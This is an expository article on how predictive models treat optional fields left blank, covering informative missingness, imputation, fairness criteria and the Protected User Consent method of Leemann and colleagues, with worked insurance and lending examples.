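# Optional Data in Machine Learning: When Leaving a Field Blank Changes the Decision

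## What a blank field tells a model

Optional data are facts about a person that a predictive model uses when it has them but doesn't require. Insurers, lenders, colleges and hospitals all run models that use such data. An applicant must answer some questions and may skip others, and either way the model has to produce a number, such as a premium, a credit score or a risk of death. People who skip a question often differ from those who answer it, and a model trained on past cases in the ordinary way learns this difference. Two applicants who gave identical answers to every required question can then get different results because one left an optional field blank.

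### A short application form

A small lender, for example, requires all applicants to state their annual income and years in their present job. These are the base features, b. Applicants may also state their savings balance, which is the optional feature, z. An availability indicator, A, equals 1 when the lender has the balance and 0 when the field is blank. The outcome, Y, which the lender learns some years later, is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) uses similar notation and studies models in which people decide for themselves what to disclose.

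A sharer is someone who chose to give their savings balance, and a non-sharer is someone who chose not to. One non-sharer dislikes giving bank details to strangers, while another has forty dollars in the account and would rather the lender didn't know. Leemann and colleagues note that people may also think the information is irrelevant, fear that it will leak or reach a third party, or expect no benefit from sharing it. But many blanks come from people who made no such choice. Some applicants have no savings account and so no balance to report. When the field requires a paid medical test or an exam with a fee, some people leave it blank because they couldn't afford one. Others never saw the question, because the branch used an old form or a nurse never ordered the test. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and Varoquaux, 2019) gives a hospital example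 in which staff may find some measurements impractical on a patient in a critical state, so whether a value is missing is related to how sick the patient is.

In the lender's database all of these are the same empty cell. Someone who concludes from the empty cell that the hidden balance is probably low is drawing an adverse inference. That guess is right about the applicant with forty dollars and may be quite wrong about the one who values privacy. (If lenders always guess this way, applicants with decent balances have a reason to disclose, then those with middling ones, a process that economists call unraveling.)

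### Why training produces an average

Ordinary training can lead a model to treat blanks differently, even if the model contains no theory of why people leave fields blank. Training means searching for the model with the lowest average penalty on past cases, using a loss function to turn each prediction error into a penalty. A common loss function is squared error, (Y − prediction)².

A fixed model has to give the same prediction, call it c, to everyone whose inputs are identical, since the inputs are all it has to go on. Within such a group the average penalty splits into two parts:

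average of (Y − c)² = variance of Y in the group + (group average of Y − c)²

The lender's choice of c doesn't affect the variance, and the other part is zero exactly when c equals the group average. So the best prediction under squared error is the average outcome among people with the same inputs. Statisticians call this a conditional expectation and write it E[Y | inputs]. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes, has the same best prediction.

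The prediction then depends on which borrowers count as having "the same inputs". Suppose the lender's files hold 100 past borrowers with the same income and the same years in their job. Sixty of them gave a savings balance, and 3 of those defaulted. Forty left it blank, and 8 of those defaulted. A base model, trained only on everyone's base features, puts all 100 in one group and predicts an 11% chance of default for each. A full-feature model, trained on the base features and the optional feature with blanks filled or marked, can put the forty in a group of their own, where the average is 20%. For those forty, predicting 11% gives an average squared error of 0.1681, and predicting 20% gives 0.1600. The difference is tiny, but training favors such reductions in error wherever the data allow them, so the model can learn to treat blanks as a sign of risk without anyone at the lender deciding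 that it should.

The sharers in the example default at 5% on average. The base model's 11% is the weighted mean of the two groups, 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%, so whenever non-sharers do worse than average, sharers must do better. A lender that ignores the blank therefore overestimates risk for sharers as a group and underestimates it for non-sharers, and switching to a model that uses the blank changes whose risk is misestimated.

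### Rubin's three kinds of missing data

Whether blanks predict anything depends on how they arose. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018), researchers before 1976 commonly assumed that values were missing totally at random. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin worked out the weakest general conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps and still draw correct conclusions. His paper led to a classification of missing data into three kinds.

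Data are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap does not depend on any of the values, recorded or missing. Stef van Buuren's online textbook, under *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, gives the example of a weighing scale that ran out of batteries. Data are missing at random when the chance of a gap depends only on recorded values. Josse and colleagues illustrate this with a survey in which older people are less inclined to reveal their income and everyone's age is recorded. If rich people are less inclined to reveal their income, so that the gap depends on the missing income itself, the data are missing not at random.

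The term "missing at random" can be misleading, because the blanks can follow a very strong pattern as long as the recorded features account for it. Specialists don't entirely agree on how to use the term either. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found authors using it for two different conditions, one about the gaps that actually occurred and a stricter one about all the gaps that might have occurred. They also point out that Rubin's 1976 paper never used the phrase "missing completely at random".

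For prediction the useful result takes one step. Suppose that, among people with the same b, the chance of a blank is the same whatever their z and whatever their Y. Leemann and colleagues state missing at random in this form, with the outcome included. Bayes' rule then gives

P(Y | b, A = 0) = P(Y | b) × P(A = 0 | b, Y) / P(A = 0 | b) = P(Y | b)

because the two probabilities of a blank are equal and cancel. Once b is known, the blank adds nothing. In the lender's files the forty non-sharers would default at about 11%, give or take chance, and the two models would agree about them. An ordinary full-feature model, if it fits perfectly, would already treat them as though the box had never existed.

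Including Y in that condition matters because a blank can carry information about the outcome even when it carries none about the hidden value. Rubin's scheme gives the outcome no special role, and Josse and colleagues construct a case that shows what can go wrong. A feature X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides whether it goes missing, so the gaps are unrelated to X. The outcome is X plus some noise when the feature is present and three times X when it is absent. Someone who learned the rule from complete records and filled each gap with the average, 1/2, would predict 1/2, but the right prediction for a blank is 3/2. A blank can also carry information about the hidden value and still be useless for predicting the outcome. For example, people may systematically hide low balances, but if neither the balance nor the act of hiding it has any bearing on default once income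 and job tenure are known, the blank doesn't help predict default.

The property to look for is therefore informative missingness, meaning that a blank helps predict the outcome even after the base features are known. It is also easier to check than Rubin's categories. Mohan and Pearl note that missing at random in Rubin's sense is untestable, since it is a condition on values nobody has. Informative missingness involves only b, A and Y, which the lender has for past borrowers. The lender can check for it by comparing default rates between people with and without a blank at the same b, at least where there are enough borrowers of each kind and their outcomes are known.

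### Filling the gap does not hide it

Most learning algorithms need a number in every cell. The standard remedy is imputation, which fills each blank with zero, the column's average, or a value predicted from the person's other answers. If a column contains 1, a blank and 7, mean imputation fills the blank with 4. Imputation usually doesn't stop the blank from affecting the model's decision, even though the filled record looks like any other.

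If blanks are filled with the average savings balance of $4,317.62, hardly anyone who shared their balance will have reported exactly that sum. A flexible model can learn that records with this value default at 20% and predict accordingly. Josse and colleagues prove a version of this for filling with any constant, where the algorithm learns the filled-in value and uses it to detect that the entry was missing. Filling with zero mixes the blanks with accounts that really are empty, so the prediction for someone who didn't share their balance may partly reflect people with no savings. Avoiding this mixture is better for accuracy, and Josse and colleagues suggest filling blanks with a value outside the possible range so that the model can identify every blank.

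A lender can't rely on a more sophisticated filling method to hide which fields were blank, either. Suppose the lender predicts each missing balance from income and job tenure. Real balances scatter around that prediction, while filled ones equal it exactly. In a plot of all three features, the filled records therefore lie on a thin sheet running through the cloud of complete records. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) uses this picture to prove that for almost every smooth way of filling, and whatever caused the gaps, a sufficiently powerful learner can reach the best possible prediction, which takes account of which fields were blank. The proof assumes continuous features and unlimited data. The best prediction may also jump abruptly at the sheet, which is hard to learn from a real sample, so an actual model may recover the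 blanks only in part.

Deleting the availability indicator fails for a simpler reason. Leemann and colleagues observe that the column for z still contains either the marker for a missing entry or its stand-in, which reveals A. Some software doesn't need a stand-in. According to its documentation, *HistGradientBoostingClassifier*, a tree-based classifier in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, reserves a separate bin for missing values and determines at each branching point whether records with a blank should go left or right.

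Engineers also have good reasons to keep the indicator. Scikit-learn's guide, *Imputation of missing values*, advises flagging missing entries when the goal is prediction, even if they are missing completely at random. *The Missing Indicator Method* (2022) proves that the flag captures the signal when missingness is informative and, given enough data, does no harm when it isn't. In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) tested whether flags help even with purely random gaps. They shuffled the flags within each record, which keeps the number of blanks but scrambles which fields they belong to. The true flags improved predictions, while the shuffled flags made them worse, except with XGBoost, a tree-based method, where the shuffled flags made no difference. A flag probably helps by letting the model discount a made-up number, which is different from drawing conclusions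 about the person who left the field empty. But the same column of zeros and ones serves both purposes, and ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them.

### Blanks that appear only after training

All of this assumes that the training data contained blanks. If a lender required the savings balance until last year and then made it optional, a model trained only on the earlier records cannot have learned what a blank predicts. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, make the general point that modelling missingness requires enough observations of it during training, and that changes in who leaves what blank are particularly common in medicine.

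A lender's model still has to handle applications with blanks. Sometimes the missing value doesn't matter. If a model approves only people with both a high income and high savings, it can reject someone with a low income without knowing their savings. McTavish and colleagues found that decision trees can handle a surprising number of incomplete records in this way. When the value does matter, the lender needs a convention. It may fill in the average, which treats everyone who withholds their balance as a typical saver. In the scikit-learn classifier, if a field had no blanks in training, a record that leaves it blank follows the branch that held the most training records. This could help or hurt the applicant, and it isn't based on any evidence about people who leave the field blank.

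### Prediction and fairness

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have standard criteria for comparing how a model treats two groups. The groups are usually defined by a trait such as race or sex, but they could also be people who fill in an optional field and people who leave it blank. Statistical parity requires that both groups receive the favourable prediction at the same rate. Equalized odds requires that, among people with the same actual outcome, both groups receive each prediction at the same rate. A model can satisfy either criterion and still use the blank field to make its predictions, so neither criterion determines what a lender may infer from it.

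In the invented files above, 20% is accurate for the forty borrowers with a blank as a group. The same figure applies to the one hiding forty dollars, the one who distrusts banks and the one whose branch had run out of the new forms. A lender that uses optional data can therefore check its records to see whether a blank predicts the outcome once the base features are known. If it does, the lender must still decide whether it is fair to use that prediction against the person who left the field blank, which its records cannot settle.

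## The optional fitness app: how standard training separates two similar customers

Leemann and colleagues introduce the problem with five imaginary customers of a health insurer. The insurer knows each customer's state and insurance plan, which are the base features. Customers may also share a fitness score from an app, which is the optional feature. The model predicts what each customer will cost. Three of the five live in the same state and have the same plan. Two of them supplied a fitness score and cost the insurer $3,000 and $5,000. The third left the score blank and cost $64,000.

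These three people have the same base features, so a base model trained with squared error predicts their average, ($3,000 + $5,000 + $64,000) / 3 = $24,000, for each of them. A full-feature model also uses the score, including whether it is blank. If the model is flexible enough to fit every distinct record, it predicts $64,000 for the customer whose score is blank, because no one else in the table with the same state and plan has a blank score.

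| Fitness score | Actual cost | Full-feature model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | $3,000 | $3,000 | $24,000 |
| Given | $5,000 | $5,000 | $24,000 |
| Blank | $64,000 | $64,000 | $24,000 |

(The two sharers get separate predictions as long as their scores differ. If the scores were equal, both would get $4,000.)

Suppose a new customer with the same state and plan chooses not to install the app. The full-feature model also predicts $64,000 for this person, based on one other customer's medical bills. In an earlier version of the paper, Leemann and colleagues made the same point with three college applicants who had taken the same advanced courses and had the same grade average. The college admitted the two who sent a test score and rejected the one who didn't, so a full-feature model gives that applicant no chance of admission, while a base model gives a two-in-three chance.

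Five rows show that ordinary training can produce the effect, but not whether a blank field raises or lowers the predicted cost in real life. If the non-sharer had cost $2,000, the same training would have predicted $2,000 for them, below the base model's $3,333. A sensible insurer also wouldn't base a prediction on one person. Most practical models pool a rare record with similar ones, which would move the $64,000 prediction partway towards the others.

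### The size of the gap

A short derivation gives the gap between the two models for any group of people with the same base features b. Let α stand for P(A = 1 | b), the fraction of them who share. Let m₁ be the average outcome among the sharers and m₀ the average among the non-sharers. The base model predicts the average over everyone with those base features:

E[Y | b] = α m₁ + (1 − α) m₀

For a blank, the full-feature model predicts m₀. Subtracting one from the other gives

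m₀ − E[Y | b] = α (m₀ − m₁)

So the gap is the fraction who share, times the difference between the average outcomes of non-sharers and sharers. In the insurance table, α is 2/3, m₁ is $4,000 and m₀ is $64,000, so the gap is 2/3 of $60,000, or $40,000. For the lender's files in the previous section, the gap is 0.6 × 15 = 9 percentage points, the difference between 11% and 20%.

Sharers' predictions move the other way, by (1 − α)(m₀ − m₁) on average. Here, the two sharers' predictions fall by $20,000 each, which offsets the $40,000 increase for the third customer. If premiums followed the predictions, the insurer would collect the same total under either model, but switching to the full-feature model would shift $40,000 of it onto the customer who kept the score private.

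The factor α has a slightly odd consequence. For a given difference between the two groups, leaving the field blank costs most where hardly anyone does it. If 95% of customers share, a non-sharer's prediction departs from the base model's by 95% of the difference. If 5% share, it departs by only 5%, since the base model's average is already mostly an average of non-sharers. (In practice m₀ and m₁ would change too as more people shared, so an insurer couldn't vary α by itself.)

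### Are people who take part really cheaper?

The $60,000 difference is made up, but evidence from workplace health schemes suggests that its direction is realistic. Jones, Molitor and Reif, in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, studied a programme that over 56% of eligible employees joined. In the year before it began, future participants already had lower medical spending and healthier habits than non-participants. The programme had no significant effect on total medical spending in its first year, so taking part indicated low costs but apparently didn't cause them. Jones and colleagues suggest that such programmes may act as a screening mechanism, saving employers money by attracting or keeping staff with lower medical costs even if nobody gets healthier. An insurer's model could learn the same pattern from which customers leave the fitness app field blank.

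A South African study, *Clustering of risk factors for non-communicable disease and healthcare expenditure in employees*, compared 2,867 employees who attended a wellness day with 46,789 insured employees who did not. The central figure for total healthcare spending was 7,277 rand among those who attended and 12,341 rand among those who did not. The non-attendees included employees who chose not to come, were off work sick, or were on another shift or at another site, and the researchers could not separate these groups. Employees who were off sick had not declined to attend, but they probably account for some of the extra hospital spending. Age or type of plan may also explain part of the difference, so a difference between whole groups is not enough to show informative missingness.

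### Measuring the disadvantage

Leemann and colleagues tested how much a blank changes the predictions of ordinary models. They used eight existing datasets and treated one feature in each as optional. For each dataset they trained two random forests, which are models that average the answers of many decision trees. They trained one on the base features alone and the other on all the features, with zeros in place of the blanks. They then compared the two forests' average predictions on only the records with a blank.

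The COMPAS dataset describes criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict whether they reoffend within two years. The optional feature was the number of prior offences. For defendants whose number was blank, the average predicted chance of the favourable outcome was 51.19% under the base model and 32.86% under the full-feature model. In a dataset of 768 women tested for diabetes, with glucose level as the optional feature, the average chance for records with a blank fell from 60.27% under the base model to 45.19% under the full-feature model. In two other datasets, where the task is to predict a quantity, the full-feature model's predictions for records with a blank were lower than the base model's by 18.8% ("income") and 5.2% ("insurance").

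The paper doesn't quite spell out what "favourable" means in the first two cases. According to its appendix, the researchers made values more likely to be blank when they pointed to a negative outcome, including high counts of prior offences and high glucose. The favourable outcomes must therefore be not reoffending and not having diabetes. The earlier version of the paper supports this reading. For the same two features, it reported that the predicted chance of the negative outcome rose when the model could use the blank, from 35.56% to 89.50% for COMPAS and from 28.09% to 56.91% for diabetes. On this reading, the later figures show that a defendant's predicted chance of reoffending rises from about 49% to about 67% when the model can use the blank.

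The names of the other two datasets are misleading. According to the dataset's page on OpenML (2022), a public repository, the "insurance" data come from a 1993 survey of married women in the United States, and the outcome is how many hours a week each woman worked, not premiums or claims. The 5.2% is therefore a shortfall in predicted working hours for women whose years of potential work experience were blank. The "income" data come from the US census, but the researchers log-normalised the incomes before training, so the 18.8% may not be a percentage of dollars.

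Leemann and colleagues repeated the test with other ways of filling the blanks and other learning algorithms. The table gives the change in the average prediction for records with a blank, relative to the base model. The first three rows are in percentage points and the others in percent.

| Dataset and optional feature | Random forest, blanks filled with the average | Random forest, shallow trees | Gradient boosting | Extra trees |
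|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes: glucose | −13.0 | −15.2 | −9.8 | −22.5 |
| COMPAS: prior offences | −17.6 | −37.9 | −41.5 | −24.0 |
| Adult (income above $50,000): education | −2.4 | −0.8 | −3.8 | −2.7 |
| Income: hours worked | −18.5% | −24.5% | −20.4% | −19.9% |
| Insurance: work experience | −5.1% | −5.4% | −5.6% | −5.4% |
| California house values: median income | −4.7% | −16.1% | −8.9% | −9.1% |

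Every entry is negative, which is good evidence that the effect isn't a quirk of one algorithm or of filling with zeros. The size of the effect is much less consistent. For COMPAS, the drop more than doubles between the ordinary random forest and gradient boosting, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Shallow trees can test only a few conditions for each record, so a blank that suggests a long list of prior offences probably affects their predictions more. The adult figure of −2.4 points is a fall from 13.77% to 11.35%, which cuts the predicted chance of a high income by more than a sixth.

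### What the simulated blanks leave out

For the six datasets in the table, the researchers created the blanks themselves. They started from complete records and deleted values at random, with a probability that depended on the value:

P(A = 0 | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(z − average z)))

A record with an average value had a 50% chance of losing it. The sign of λ determines whether high or low values disappear more often, and its size determines how steeply the chance rises. In a follow-up test with several optional features, the chosen steepness gave a value one standard deviation on the unfavourable side of the average about a 73% chance of disappearing, and a value equally far on the favourable side about a 27% chance.

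This procedure builds in a link between blanks and unfavorable values. If the optional feature helps predict the outcome, people who leave it blank will usually do worse than others with the same base features, and an accurate full-feature model should predict worse outcomes for them. The experiment shows that common algorithms find this link even when the blanks are filled in. It can't show how large the disadvantage would be for real people who decline to share, because a steeper or shallower curve would have given different numbers. The simulation also treats people with the same value as equally likely to withhold it, so it doesn't account for those who distrust insurers in general or can't afford the device that records the score.

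None of the eight datasets records a person refusing to share information. The data weren't collected by asking for volunteers. For example, a court counted prior offences and a clinic measured glucose. Only two of the datasets have natural blanks, and neither is about people. One contains 527 records from a water treatment plant, where a measurement of oxygen demand is sometimes missing. The other covers 368 horses with colic, and its optional feature is the appearance of fluid drawn from the abdomen, which isn't available for every horse.

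### Why the usual fairness criteria don't solve it

Research on fairness with missing data usually addresses a different problem from the one optional data raises. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025), for example, studies gaps that fall unevenly across demographic groups. If an analyst deletes all incomplete records and one group has more of them, the model has fewer examples of that group and may predict less accurately for it. With optional data, the non-sharers are the group that needs protecting. The insurer also has a legitimate use for the fitness score when a customer supplies it, so the aim can't be to make sharing irrelevant. This makes it hard to treat the availability indicator A as a protected attribute, like race or sex, and apply an existing fairness method. Leemann and colleagues want non-sharers to get a prediction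 based only on the data they gave, sharers to get the best prediction from all the data they gave, and the whole model to be at least as accurate as the base model.

The easiest method to apply is fairness through unawareness, which leaves A out of the model's inputs. It fails because the filled-in column still reveals which entries were blank, as Le Morvan and colleagues showed. In the experiment above, the disadvantage was about the same whether the blanks were filled with zeros, averages or medians.

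Statistical parity requires equal rates of favourable predictions for customers who share the score and customers who don't, even if the two groups differ in base features that have nothing to do with withholding. Suppose medical care is expensive in one state and most customers there leave the score blank. To equalise the rates, the insurer would have to cancel out part of the price difference between states, even though it knows every customer's state. Leemann and colleagues add that an insurer might have to lower the scores of people who shared to reach parity.

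Equalized odds requires equal error rates for sharers and non-sharers, but the rates ought to differ because a fitness score gives the model more information. Suppose the insurer can recognise 90 of every 100 low-cost customers who share their score, but only 70 of every 100 who don't. It could raise the 70 to 90 by being more lenient with all non-sharers, but it would then mistake more high-cost non-sharers for low-cost ones, and equalized odds requires that error rate to match too. To meet both requirements, the insurer generally has to make its predictions for sharers worse, which defeats the purpose of collecting the score.

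Leemann and colleagues also tested both criteria on simulated data with two base features and one optional feature. They imposed statistical parity on one random forest and equalized odds on another, and found that both could still penalise people who withheld the optional feature, compared with a model that used only the data each person had supplied.

Conditional statistical parity comes closest. It requires equal average predictions for sharers and non-sharers with the same base features, so the difference between states is no longer a problem. But if the insurer gives sharers their best predictions, which average m₁, it must also predict m₁ for non-sharers. In the insurance table, the customer who cost $64,000 would get a prediction of $4,000. The sharer who cost $5,000 would also do better by deleting the fitness score.

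Leemann and colleagues use an extreme case to show that this can be less accurate than never having asked for the optional feature. Take people with the same b, and suppose that every sharer has outcome 1, every non-sharer has outcome 0, and the value of z adds nothing. As before, α is the fraction who share. The base model predicts α for everyone. It is off by 1 − α for the sharers, who make up a fraction α of the group, and off by α for the non-sharers, who make up 1 − α. Its average squared error is

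α(1 − α)² + (1 − α)α² = α(1 − α)

The model with conditional parity predicts 1 for everyone. It is right about sharers and off by 1 for non-sharers, so its average squared error is 1 − α. That is larger than α(1 − α) whenever anyone leaves the field blank. If one person in ten shares, the two errors are 0.9 and 0.09.

Nobody's outcome depends entirely on whether they filled in a box, but the problem doesn't need anything so extreme. Let v be the variance among sharers of the predictions based on z, which measures how much the optional feature helps to tell them apart. Working through the same sums in general shows that, for people with a given b, conditional parity has a larger squared error than the base model exactly when

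(1 − α)²(m₀ − m₁)² > αv

The insurance table easily meets this condition. The average squared error there is 1,200 million squared dollars with conditional parity and about 801 million with the base model. Conditional parity does better when most people share their optional data, when the two groups are alike, or when the optional feature is very informative.

Results were mixed on real records with simulated blanks. In the earlier version of the paper, a random forest with conditional parity misclassified 40.75% of COMPAS defendants, compared with 38.17% for the base model. On the diabetes data, it misclassified 30.42%, compared with 33.21% for the base model. The problem with conditional parity is that it judges non-sharers as though they were average sharers. The base model instead uses the average of everyone with the same base features. Leemann and colleagues build Protected User Consent,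 their own rule for non-sharers, on that average.

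## Protected User Consent: a rule that ignores the choice to withhold

Protected User Consent (PUC) gives a non-sharer the prediction of a base model and gives a sharer the best prediction from everything they supplied. In 2022 Leemann and colleagues called this rule Optional Feature Fairness. They designed it to protect non-sharers without making the model less accurate than the base model. They could train such a model only by fitting many separate models or by using one particular kind of regression, and they left decision trees, neural networks and other loss functions for later. In the next version they added a training method that works with almost any learning algorithm. In the 2024 version they renamed the rule and based it on consent, because the decision not to share is itself information that the person hasn't agreed to let anyone use.

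An invented example shows how the rule works. A health insurer has 100 customers with the same base features and charges each customer their predicted cost. Fifty share a fitness score and cost $2,000 each, and fifty withhold it and cost $6,000 each. The sums based on this example here are not from Leemann and colleagues.

| Model | Sharers pay | Non-sharers pay | Mean squared error (in thousands of dollars, squared) | Total premiums |
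|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | $4,000 | $4,000 | 4 | $400,000 |
| Full-feature model | $2,000 | $6,000 | 0 | $400,000 |
| Conditional parity | $2,000 | $2,000 | 8 | $200,000 |
| PUC | $2,000 | $4,000 | 2 | $300,000 |

PUC halves the base model's error, and customers who withhold their fitness data pay what they would have paid if the insurer had never asked for it. But all the customers together cost the insurer $400,000, which is $100,000 more than they pay in total.

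### The Availability Inference Restriction

Leemann and colleagues needed to define when a model uses someone's choice to withhold. Requiring the prediction for a non-sharer to be some function g(b) of the base features alone isn't enough, because the insurer could train g only on the records of past non-sharers. Such a model has no input for the blank, but it would still predict $6,000, since everyone in its training data had left the field blank.

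The Availability Inference Restriction therefore has two parts. The prediction for a non-sharer must be a function g(b), and g must not predict non-sharers' outcomes better than the best base model does:

average loss of g among non-sharers ≥ average loss of the best base model among non-sharers

The restriction rests on the idea that a model that does better on non-sharers than one fitted to the whole population must have learned something specific to non-sharers. Leemann and colleagues derive the condition for yes-or-no outcomes by comparing probabilities. P(Y | b) ignores the choice to withhold, while P(Y | b, A = 0) makes full use of it. The restriction excludes any g that is, on average, closer to P(Y | b, A = 0) than P(Y | b) is.

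Leemann and colleagues then look for the model with the smallest loss that meets this restriction and gives sharers their most accurate prediction. Their answer is PUC:

- if A = 0, predict E[Y | b]
- if A = 1, predict E[Y | b, A = 1, z]

(For loss functions other than squared error, the number that minimises the expected loss replaces the average.)

One weakness of the restriction is that it limits how accurate a prediction may be but not how harsh. In the example, non-sharers actually cost $6,000, so charging them $4,000 or $8,000 is off by $2,000 either way. Both prices have the same squared error, so both meet the restriction with the smallest loss it allows. It forbids every price between them, including the correct $6,000. In the lender's files from the first section, the true default rate for non-sharers is 20%, so predicting 29% would do as well as the base model's 11%.

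So the restriction and minimal loss together do not rule out a penalty. The proof by Leemann and colleagues correctly shows that the base prediction is one of the best permitted choices, but it isn't the only one. PUC protects non-sharers by selecting the base prediction. The restriction also applies only on average across all non-sharers, so an insurer could predict their costs perfectly in one state if it made large enough errors in another. The PUC formula doesn't allow this because it fixes the prediction separately for every b. It would be simpler to make the formula itself the requirement.

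### Why PUC is at least as accurate as the base model

The proof takes the two groups in turn. For sharers with a given b and z, PUC predicts the number that minimises their expected loss. The base model also predicts some number for them, and it can't do better than the minimum:

expected loss of PUC given b, z and A = 1 ≤ expected loss of the base model given b, z and A = 1

This holds for every b and z, so it also holds on average over all sharers. For non-sharers, the two models make the same prediction, so their losses are equal. The overall loss is the sharers' loss times P(A = 1) plus the non-sharers' loss times P(A = 0), so PUC's overall loss is at most the base model's.

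For squared error it is easy to work out the size of the improvement. With α for the fraction who share, m₁ and m₀ for the average outcomes of sharers and non-sharers, and v for the variance of sharers' predictions, as before,

base model's error − PUC's error = α[(1 − α)²(m₀ − m₁)² + v]

PUC's error − full-feature model's error = (1 − α)α²(m₀ − m₁)²

In the example, v is zero because every sharer costs the same, and both differences are 2.

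In the first formula, only v depends on the optional feature's value. The other term reflects how sharers as a group differ from non-sharers. If the fifty sharers had each sent the insurer a random number instead of a fitness score, PUC would still charge them $2,000. So PUC uses the choice to share, even though it ignores the choice to withhold. The average price difference between sharers and non-sharers with the same base features therefore only shrinks, from m₀ − m₁ to (1 − α)(m₀ − m₁). In the insurance example, non-sharers still pay twice as much as sharers on average.

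PUC also doesn't guarantee that sharing will help. A customer whose fitness score predicts a cost of $7,000 would pay $7,000 if they shared it and $4,000 if they left it out. Leemann and colleagues defend this, arguing that if sharing could never hurt, the model would have to treat everyone who withholds a test score as though they had the worst possible one. In their view, a college or insurer that wants this should make the question compulsory. Elsewhere in the paper, they use another way to make sure sharing never hurts, charging each sharer either the base price or their own predicted cost, whichever is lower, which protects everyone but costs the insurer more.

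### Several optional features

When a person supplies some optional features and withholds others, PUC predicts the average outcome of everyone with the same base features who supplied at least those optional features, with the same values. Suppose the insurer also asks for sleep records. Someone who supplies only a fitness score gets the average cost of all customers with that score and the same base features, whether or not those customers supplied sleep records, so PUC doesn't treat withholding the records as evidence about the person's cost.

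The proof that PUC is at least as accurate as the base model covers a single optional feature, and with three the guarantee can fail. For example, suppose sixty people have the same base features, and there are three optional features whose values don't help predict cost. Thirty people supply all three and cost $2,000 each. The other thirty supply only one, ten for each feature, and cost $6,000 each. The base model predicts $4,000 for everyone, with a mean squared error of 4 (in thousands of dollars, squared). PUC correctly predicts $2,000 for those who supplied everything. For someone who supplied only one feature, it averages the ten people who supplied only that feature with the thirty who supplied all three, and predicts (10 × $6,000 + 30 × $2,000) / 40 = $3,000. That is $3,000 too low, so the mean squared error over all sixty people is 4.5, higher than the base model's. The error is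 higher because the thirty people who supplied everything are included in all three averages and lower each one. An extreme pattern like this is probably rare, but someone who uses PUC with several optional features should check its accuracy against the base model's.

Training is also harder. A person can supply or withhold each of r optional features, which gives 2^r possible combinations. Five features give 32 and ten give 1,024. The 2022 version fitted a separate model for each combination, using every record that had at least the features in that combination. It also included a shortcut for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of the inputs. If the optional features and their blanks are independent of one another once the outcome and base features are known, all 2^r models can be worked out from r + 1 fitted ones.

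Leemann and colleagues tested this shortcut on four datasets. One covered applicants for home-equity credit and had five optional features. On that dataset, the shortcut needed 6 fitted models instead of 32 and misclassified 30.11% of applicants, compared with 30.55% for the 32 separate models and 36.48% for the base model. Its predictions differed from those of the separate models by 3.41 percentage points on average, while the base model's differed by 14.75 points. A small difference isn't surprising, because the independence condition is unlikely to hold exactly for real applicants.

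### Training by copying records

The later training method changes the data and leaves the learning algorithm alone. For one optional feature it has three steps:

1. Copy every record in which the person supplied the optional feature.
2. Blank the optional feature in the copy, but keep the base features and the outcome.
3. Train an ordinary model on the original records and the copies together.

In the insurance table of the previous section, copying gives three records with a blank fitness score, with costs of $3,000, $5,000 and $64,000. For a blank, a flexible model predicts their average, $24,000, the same as the base model's prediction. The two original records with a fitness score remain, so the predictions for people who shared their scores don't change. Everyone now has a record with a blank, so a blank no longer helps predict cost.

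With r optional features, the training data needs 2^k versions of the record of a person who supplied k of them, one for each subset they could have supplied. If people supply each feature half the time, the number of records grows by a factor of about (3/2)^r, which is roughly 7.6 for five optional features. Leemann and colleagues report growth of this size.

They also describe a sampling version that keeps the dataset at its original size. It draws records at random, giving a record with k supplied features a weight of 2^k, then tosses a coin for each supplied feature and blanks the feature on tails. The tosses produce any particular version of the record with probability 1/2^k. Multiplying this by the weight of 2^k gives 1, so every version of every record is equally likely to appear, as in the full set of copies. An algorithm that learns from small random batches of data can do this sampling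 during training.

Leemann and colleagues prove that predictions trained on the sampled data approach the PUC formula as the data grow. For features with finitely many possible values, the expected squared gap is at most

2^r × |X|² × (σ² + μ²) / N

plus a term that shrinks faster. N is the number of sampled records and |X| is the number of different records that are possible. σ² is the largest variance of the outcome for any of those records, and μ² is the largest squared average outcome. Doubling the data therefore halves the bound. The factor 2^r is there because random blanking makes complete records rarer: a record with every optional feature filled in may appear as little as 1/2^r times as often as it did in the original data.

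The bound grows even faster than 2^r. A new yes-or-no optional feature has three possible entries (yes, no and blank), so it can triple |X| and multiply |X|² by nine. Together with the doubling of 2^r, this makes the bound 18 times as large. The bound is a worst case because the proof uses a deliberately wasteful method that sets aside a separate batch of data for each possible record, whereas a practical algorithm learns from similar records at the same time.

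### Accuracy on real datasets

The theory describes perfect predictions, so Leemann and colleagues also compared trained models. This table shows their results for six datasets. Each dataset has one optional feature, with blanks created by the simulation described in the previous section. Lower numbers are better.

| Dataset | Base model | PUC | Full-feature model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (% misclassified) | 29.30 | 26.95 | 25.83 |
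| COMPAS (% misclassified) | 42.89 | 39.55 | 38.51 |
| Adult (% misclassified) | 16.05 | 15.62 | 15.38 |
| Income (squared error × 100) | 85.09 | 81.52 | 79.76 |
| California house values (squared error × 100) | 13.98 | 12.55 | 11.90 |
| Insurance: working hours (squared error × 100) | 262.43 | 254.84 | 249.31 |

PUC's accuracy falls between that of the other two models every time, as the theory predicts. It keeps 58% to 76% of the full-feature model's improvement over the base model. The loss of accuracy seems to fall almost entirely on non-sharers. Among sharers in COMPAS, PUC misclassified 36.89% of defendants, compared with 36.81% for the full-feature model. On the three datasets with numerical outcomes, PUC was slightly more accurate for sharers than the full-feature model.

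The method also removed most of the disadvantage of leaving a field blank. With a random forest and blanks filled with the average, training with copies reduced the earlier drop for COMPAS defendants with a blank from 17.6 percentage points to 0.2. For California house values, PUC's predictions for records with a blank were 4.2% above the base model's.

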